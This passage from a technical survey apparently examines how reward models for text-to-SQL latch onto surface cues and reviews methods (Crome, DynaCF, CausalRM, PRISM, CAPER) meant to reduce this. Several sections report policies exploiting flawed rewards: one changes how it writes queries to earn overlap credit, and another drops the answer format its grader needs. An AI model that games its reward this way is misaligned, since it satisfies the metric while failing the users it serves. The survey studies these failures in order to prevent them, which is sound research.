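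The Bradley–Terry reward model that Weng and colleagues tested alongside it is even harder to inspect. It receives no reference query, so a developer cannot check whether a high score came with a close match. It could wrongly favour the query with 'female' in the college example, which execution match and the text-matching credits mark down but schema credit does not. If it does, the two-word overlap results give some idea of how a policy would respond, since an overlap credit with a third of the weight of execution match was enough to change how the policy wrote queries.

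## Training methods that make reward models less dependent on surface features

Changing what a reward model has learned requires changing its training examples, loss or internal structure. Most methods come from work on chat assistants, where the usual surface features are length, formatting and flattery. A chat reward model can ignore all three without losing much, but a SQL reward model can't ignore names and literals because a correct query has to use the right ones. The only methods in this section that researchers have tested on SQL are ones that score parts of a query instead of the whole.

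### Adding pairs that differ in one respect

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, present Crome, a method that adds two kinds of artificial answer pairs to the training data. For the first kind, a language model identifies which qualities matter in an answer to a given question, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of those qualities while changing as little else as possible. The better version is labeled as preferred. The second kind is labeled a tie. In the main version of Crome, a tie consists of two answers paired with an unrelated question, so neither is useful.

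Pairs with a preferred answer go into the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. For a tie, the loss is

−½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest when the scores are equal. The researchers weighted both losses equally and kept only artificial pairs on which an ordinary reward model was unsure or wrong.

The Crome reward models were trained on general chat preferences. With a 9-billion-parameter base model, accuracy on RewardBench was 79.1% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, 83.5% for RRM (an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs) and 85.5% for Crome. Crome also did better on the edited answers in reWordBench. In one test with models that compare two answers directly, average accuracy was 60.0% for the ordinary model, 64.7% for RRM and 67.9% for Crome.

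Srivastava and colleagues did not train a policy, but they tested best-of-N selection. When Crome and the ordinary reward model each picked from 32 candidates, GPT-4 rated Crome's pick better for 44.8% of prompts and the ordinary model's better for 21.9%. Crome's advantage grew with the number of candidates, which is encouraging because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that a flawed reward model overrates.

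### The same pairs for the college database

For SQL, running the queries can replace the language model's judgement of which answer is better. The preferred query must return the same result as the reference query on every database, and the other must return a different result from the reference on at least one. Two queries tie if they return the same result as each other on every database. The table shows these rules applied to the original college database and the altered one, in which each woman takes one course.

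| Pair | Original database | Altered database | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference query; join with COUNT(*) | 3 and 4 | 3 and 3 | Reference preferred |
| Reference query; join with 'female' | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 | Reference preferred |
| Reference query; query with IN | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | Tie |
| SUM(female_students); join with COUNT(*) | 4 and 4 | 3 and 3 | Tie |

The last pair is useful because both queries are wrong and only one has the misleading column name. Labelling the pair a tie trains the model not to give credit for the name alone.

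A developer who used only the altered database would label the pair in the first row a tie and teach the model to ignore DISTINCT. Ties therefore need more checking than preferences. Hidden copies or a formal checker would help most for checking ties.

Crome's ties with unrelated questions would help less with SQL. Pairing the 'F' and 'female' queries with "Which course has the most students?" would not change the weight given to copied literals, because neither literal appears in the question. The tie could only reduce the reward model's reliance on features of the query alone, such as DISTINCT. The question "Which female student takes the most courses?" would work better, because it keeps the word "female" while making both queries wrong.

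Srivastava and colleagues also tried making ties by correcting a rejected answer's content while keeping its style. These ties gave the best results on reWordBench, although ties with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. The SQL equivalent would be to correct a wrong query without changing its structure and pair it with the reference as a tie. For instance, 'female' could be replaced with 'F' in a query that uses `IN`.

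If the question is about Ana and a harmful edit changes `name = 'Ana'` to `name = 'David'`, only the correct query contains a literal copied from the question, so training on the pair strengthens the copying shortcut. A developer therefore needs a mix of harmful edits, some that reduce overlap with the question and some that increase it.

The most direct way to create these pairs is to store the same data in two ways. In one copy of the college database, sex_cd holds F, and in another it holds female. The question, schema and two candidate queries stay the same, but the preferred query changes. A scorer that favors queries that copy the question's wording must get one of the pairs wrong, so training on both pairs encourages it to use any sample values in its input.

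In the invented example from the theory section, 36 of 100 random pairs favoured the copied literal and 6 favoured its absence, which gave a weight of ln 6 = 1.79. Adding 42 pairs from databases stored both ways, half favouring each literal, changes the totals to 57 and 27, which lowers the weight to ln(57/27) = 0.75. Adding 42 ties in which only one query copies a literal has the same effect, because the tie loss is the average of the losses for two opposite preferences.

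However, the ranking does not change if the scorer has no other feature to use, because any positive weight on the copied literal puts the query containing it first. The added pairs help only when another feature, such as agreement with the sample values, can outweigh the copied literal.

### Measuring sensitivity during training

DynaCF, the method by Liu and colleagues, uses altered answers to decide how much each training pair should count. It alters the surface of the preferred answer, for instance by removing headings or repeated sentences, and leaves the prompt and the rejected answer alone. Let m be the score gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, and m′ the gap after the alteration. The sensitivity of the pair is

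s = average of |m − m′| + μ × (share of altered versions with m′ < 0),

where μ sets the penalty for a reversed preference. The pair's Bradley–Terry loss then gets the weight max(0.1, 1 − s).

Suppose a SQL reward model scores the college reference 0.8 higher than the `COUNT(*)` query. When the reference is rewritten with `IN`, it scores 0.1 lower than the `COUNT(*)` query. This change of 0.9 reduces the pair's weight to the minimum of 0.1. The label was right, but the model's preference depended on something the rewrite changed.

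The method recalculates these weights throughout training, which proved essential. With ordinary training, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.0% accuracy on RM-Bench, a test with subtle differences in content and style. Calculating the weights once before training lowered this to 66.4%, while updating them continually raised it to 73.1%, and raised accuracy on the hardest pairs from 41.3% to 50.0%. An untrained model has not yet learned any shortcuts, so its sensitivity is little help in predicting which ones it will learn.

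On RM-Bench's code questions, the gain was only 0.8 points (62.6% to 63.4%), and an 8-billion-parameter model gained 1.8 points. When Liu and colleagues edit code, they change the comments, layout and surrounding explanation but keep the variables and logic, so the result gives no evidence about names or literals. They tested only how well the models ranked answers and did not train a policy.

DynaCF would need some changes to work on SQL. It can already handle rewriting a join with `IN`, which changes only the answer. But renaming a column also requires changing the schema in the prompt, and sometimes the rejected query.

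In the invented example, suppose an edit could remove the copied literal from a correct query without changing its meaning. Each of the 36 pairs that favour copying would then have a sensitivity of w and a weight of 1 − w. The 6 pairs that favour not copying would keep their full weight, because DynaCF edits only the preferred query, which in those pairs has no copied literal. Training would settle where 6(1 − w) = eʷ, which gives w ≈ 0.67. As with Crome, the copied literal would matter less but still decide the ranking when the scorer has no better feature.

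Liu and colleagues tried adding the altered answers to the training data as extra preferred answers. The average over three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4% or 73.8%, depending on the weight of the extra loss. All the variants still beat ordinary training, which averaged 71.9%. The added pairs repeated the original preference with a plainer version of the good answer and included no ties or deliberately worsened answers, so the drop may be weaker evidence against Crome than it seems.

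### Separating causes from correlates inside the model

Another approach keeps the training pairs unchanged and divides the model's internal representation instead. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a causal graph in which a question and its answer give rise to two groups of hidden factors. One group determines quality, and the other covers attributes such as length. In an ordinary reward model, both groups affect the reward. The paper's model, CausalRM, is meant to remove the effect of the second group.

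CausalRM converts the language model's representation h of the question and answer into two lists of numbers, z_c with 128 entries and z_n with 512. The score is a weighted sum of the entries in z_c. Training minimises

L_pref + 0.001 (KL_c + KL_n + L_rec) − 0.05 L_adv.

L_pref is the Bradley–Terry loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each list can hold, and L_rec is the error in reconstructing h from both lists together. L_adv is the loss of a small adversary trained to predict the preferred answer from z_n alone. The rest of the model is trained to raise this loss, which should remove from z_n anything that predicts the preference.

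Yang and colleagues trained policies on mathematics and dialogue. The table shows the mathematics results, averaged over three runs and two problem sets. InfoRM limits the information in a single undivided representation, and GoalRM adds a training objective to separate good answers from bad ones.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Policy accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.9% |
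| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

A reward model's ranking accuracy is a poor guide to the size of its effect on the policy. CausalRM ranked pairs 2.2 points more accurately than the ordinary model, and its policy scored 6.2 points higher. InfoRM was only 1.8 points less accurate than the ordinary model, but its policy finished almost 20 points lower. That policy had increasingly left out the boxed final answer that the grading software needed.

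The researchers also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the dialogue training data, so that a model could use it as a shortcut. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. The ordinary model's accuracy was 59.2%, 11.4 points lower than without the phrase. CausalRM's was 70.6%, 1.7 points lower.

The loss does not fully explain this success. The planted phrase predicts the preferred answer in training, so L_adv pushes it out of z_n and L_pref favors including it in z_c. Neither term identifies the phrase as a mere correlate. The two KL terms, which limit information, seem to matter a good deal, since accuracy on this test fell to 46.0% without them. A copied literal that predicts correctness throughout the training databases could also end up in z_c, because L_adv and L_pref would treat it the same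 way as the planted phrase.

### Naming the surface feature in advance

A developer who suspects that a reward model relies on a particular surface feature can train the model to depend on it less. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) divide the factors behind a text into those that depend on a specified feature S and those that are independent of it. They train an encoder to reconstruct the text from both groups, with a penalty on any dependence between S and the independent group. They then train the reward model on the independent group alone.

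They prove that this recovers the right group of factors, up to a reversible transformation, if the factors determine the text and can be worked out from it, and if the cue varies enough to reveal which factors depend on it. Two values of the cue can be enough. On artificial data, the recovered factors matched the true ones well but not perfectly, with an average R² of 0.83.

Their two text experiments used planted cues whose usefulness changed between training and testing. In the first, the phrase "Yes, you are right." usually accompanied correct answers in training. The lowest accuracy across the test conditions was 0.63 for their method and 0.47 for an ordinary reward model. In the second, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, and the lowest accuracies were 0.60 and 0.31. Random scores gave 0.49 in both experiments, so the ordinary models could do worse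 than guessing, as the theory of shortcuts predicts. In its worst test conditions, the new method beat guessing by only 14 points in the first experiment and 11 in the second. The researchers did not train a policy.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, keep the whole representation and penalise named features in the loss. Their method, PRISM, minimises

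−log σ(Δ − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σⱼ corr(r, Φⱼ)².

Δ is the score gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, and Φⱼ is the value of surface feature j, such as length. K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar surface features and close to 0 when those features differ. Subtracting λ₁K therefore requires a larger score gap when the features are similar. The last term penalises any correlation between the score r and a surface feature within a batch of training examples.

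PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench. An ordinary reward model built on the same base model averaged 84.7% across the four categories, although the paper lists that model's overall score as 83.6%. On RM-Bench's code questions, PRISM scored 57.0%, while the best comparison model scored 57.8%. Ye and colleagues also used PRISM to produce two kinds of chat policy, one by choosing among eight candidates and the other by labeling pairs for DPO. They report that both kinds won more comparisons with GPT-4's answers than policies based on an ordinary reward model.

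The list of surface features, however, includes a language model's rating of helpfulness. People presumably preferred some answers because they were helpful, so penalizing the reward's correlation with that rating also works against the purpose of the reward model.

### When a name is both a cue and part of the meaning

This problem is typical of SQL. If someone asks "How many female students are in each course?", the column female_students holds the answer, and its name is good evidence of that. For the original question about enrolled students, the same column gives the wrong total. Ignoring the column's name would therefore make a scorer worse on the first question, even though relying on it would make the scorer fail on the second.

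In the invented training databases, 69% of queries with a copied literal are correct, compared with 27% of those without one. Ng and colleagues' method keeps only factors that are independent of the named cue, here the copied literal. If those factors alone determined whether a query was correct, the two percentages would be equal. Because they differ, the method would discard some of what makes a query correct.

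PRISM would penalise a perfect scorer on the same data. A scorer that gives 1 to every correct query and 0 to every wrong one has a correlation of 0.36 with copying. The penalty may be small, but it would push the model away from correct scoring.

Crome's theory has a related difficulty. Srivastava and colleagues prove, under simplified conditions, that training on pairs that differ in one true cause leads the model to the right causes. One condition is that changing a cause doesn't change any surface feature. The college database example breaks this condition, because changing 'female' to 'F' corrects the query but also removes the copied word.

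CausalRM's assumption is easier to defend. Yang and colleagues assume that the factors relevant to the reward (z_c) can be separated from the others (z_n), and those factors need not be individual words. "The literal matches a stored value" and "the column holds what the question asks for" could both belong to z_c, while "the literal appears in the question" belongs to z_n. Meanings can therefore be separated this way even though names can't. But the model must have enough information to represent those meanings, and the training data must favour them over the simpler cue.

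Changing the data would help all of these methods. If a developer mixes the invented training databases with an equal number of the coded ones, 58% of queries with a copied literal are correct, compared with 63% of those without one, and the correlation between correctness and copying falls to −0.05. Ng and colleagues' condition then nearly holds for this cue, and PRISM's penalty hardly affects a perfect scorer. But the varied data has already removed most of the advantage of using the shortcut.

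A SQL scorer should give the same score when names are changed consistently in the schema and the query, but it must still take the names into account. Ye and colleagues' theory describes surface changes to an answer with the prompt held fixed. Because the schema is part of the prompt, the theory would need to cover simultaneous changes to the prompt and the answer.

Ng and colleagues also prove a result for cases where nobody has specified the spurious cue. It requires several labellers who all respond to every true cause of quality, with no spurious cue influencing all of them. They say a cue that did influence all of them could not be distinguished from a true cause. Copies of a database that store the same values differently could act as the labellers. One copy would reward 'F' and another 'female', but both would reward a literal that matches the stored value. However, the proof assumes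 that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of factors, which a pass-or-fail result is not. Copies checked against the same faulty reference would also share its mistakes.

### Scoring one clause at a time

Ban and colleagues designed CAPER to teach reward models for SQL which clause made a query fail, rather than only that the query failed. They split each query into top-level clauses such as SELECT, FROM with its joins, and WHERE. They then pair clauses that share the same question, schema and preceding clauses, so surface features of those preceding clauses cancel out of the Bradley–Terry loss.

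The pairs come from two procedures. For a query that passed execution match, a program changes one element and keeps the changed query if it returns a different result. The original clause is preferred to the changed one. For a query that failed, the program finds the first clause that differs from the reference query and replaces it with the reference's version. If the repaired query runs, the reference's clause is preferred.

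The repair procedure can bring overlap with the reference back in. Take this wrong query:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM students
WHERE sex_cd = 'female' AND id IN (SELECT student_id FROM enrollment)
```

The query's only mistake is the literal, but the first clause that differs from the reference is SELECT, which uses `COUNT(*)` instead of `COUNT(DISTINCT id)`. That difference is harmless here. Replacing `COUNT(*)` gives a query that runs, so the program produces a pair in which `COUNT(*)` is the worse choice. As described, the check requires only that the repaired query runs, not that it returns the right answer.

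Ban and colleagues generated over 90,000 pairs in this way from BIRD, Spider and synthetic questions, and used them to train a 9-billion-parameter scorer. On held-out failures, the scorer ranked the faulty clause first 84.5% of the time, while the model trained only on execution labels had done no better than chance. The scorer beat a general model of the same size, prompted to find the error, by less than two points. The test labels came from the same procedure as the training labels, so the scorer could improve its results by learning patterns specific to that procedure.

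The contribution of the loss weighting is unclear. It is meant to give more weight to serious errors, judged by distance from the faulty element in the query's syntax tree. A clause that contains the faulty element is at distance zero, so the published formulas give nearly every pair the same weight. Yet removing the weighting cut the share of faults ranked first to 45.5%.

### Effects on a SQL policy

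Ban and colleagues then used the clause scores in GRPO. At the end of each clause, the policy receives half the clause's score, and after the last clause it also receives half the execution reward. Each clause gets its own advantage, based on the rewards from that clause onward. All the policies in the table started from the same fine-tuned model.

| Reward | BIRD, single answer | BIRD, majority of 8 | Spider test set, single answer |
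|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 57.56% | 61.34% | 78.71% |
| Execution match | 60.21% | 62.19% | 81.56% |
| Execution match and token matching | 57.36% | 60.49% | 79.17% |
| Execution match and clause scores | 63.56% | 69.61% | 82.63% |

Clause scores raised single-answer accuracy by 3.35 points on BIRD, or about 51 questions, and by 1.07 points on Spider's test set. The gain with majority voting was larger, at 7.4 points, which suggests that the policy's correct answers matched each other more often. Spider's development questions are a weaker test because some of them were in the scorer's training data. Each setting has only one result, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

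The token-matching reward is a direct test of rewarding surface overlap, since it gives credit for each generated token that matches the reference query's token in the same position. Adding it to execution match cancelled the whole gain from reinforcement learning on BIRD. This rule is unusually strict because one extra word early in a query shifts every later token out of place, so milder overlap rewards may do less harm. But the comparison shows that more frequent rewards are not enough by themselves.

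Clause scores have no upper limit, so a wrong query with highly rated clauses could earn more than a correct one, a risk the execution reward does not have. Pourreza and colleagues chose their weights to prevent this, but CAPER's formula does not prevent it. The higher execution accuracy suggests that this did little harm in these runs.

The scorer was also useful when it wasn't used to train a policy. When it chose among eight candidates from each of four commercial models, accuracy was 0.7 to 1.6 points higher than with majority voting. In one example, the task was to find the Italian text on a card called Ancestor's Chosen. The database stores English card names in one table and translated text in another, so the query must join them. The scorer trained on execution labels picked a query that had the right output column and language but searched for the English name in the table of translations.

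That resembles a mistake a surface-matching scorer would make. But only one of the eight candidates had the necessary join, and majority voting and random choice also missed it. The example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it occurs.

Clause scores do not supply missing information, such as whether sex_cd holds F or female. Ban and colleagues also acknowledge that a top-level clause can be too coarse. If a WHERE clause has four conditions, the label does not identify which is wrong. Randomly damaging correct queries could even encourage copying if it often replaces a literal from the question with an unrelated value.

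*Reward-SQL* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach, combining step-by-step reasoning, informed by execution, with rewards for the process. Separate steps can expose errors that a clause score misses. If a system answered the college question by listing the female students, keeping those enrolled and then counting them, it could run each step separately. A filter on 'female' would return an empty list at the first step. An empty list is sometimes correct, so a scorer would still have to judge whether it made sense.

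The table compares the methods that have measured results. The baseline for each scorer result is an ordinary reward model, except for CAPER, where it is a reward model trained only on execution labels.

| Method | What it targets | What it needs | Tested on | Scorer result | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crome, by Srivastava and colleagues | Surface features that nobody has named | A language model that can identify and edit true qualities | Chat, safety and reasoning | RewardBench: 79.1% → 85.5% | None; better best-of-N choices |
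| DynaCF, by Liu and colleagues | Features that simple edits can remove | Edits that preserve meaning | Chat, safety, mathematics and code | RM-Bench: 69.0% → 73.1% | None |
| CausalRM, by Yang and colleagues | Surface features that nobody has named | Causes that the model can separate from correlates | Mathematics and dialogue | Mathematics pairs: 67.9% → 70.1% | Mathematics: 67.8% → 74.0% |
| Independent factors, by Ng and colleagues | A named cue | True causes independent of the cue | Text with planted cues | Worst-case accuracy: 0.47 → 0.63 and 0.31 → 0.60 | None |
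| PRISM, by Ye and colleagues | Several named features | A measure of each feature, and quality uncorrelated with it | Chat, safety, mathematics and code | RewardBench: 84.7% → 87.8% | Chat: more comparisons won |
| CAPER, by Ban and colleagues | The clause that causes a failure | Reference queries and databases to run them on | SQL | Faulty clause ranked first: 25.9% → 84.5% | BIRD: 60.2% → 63.6% |
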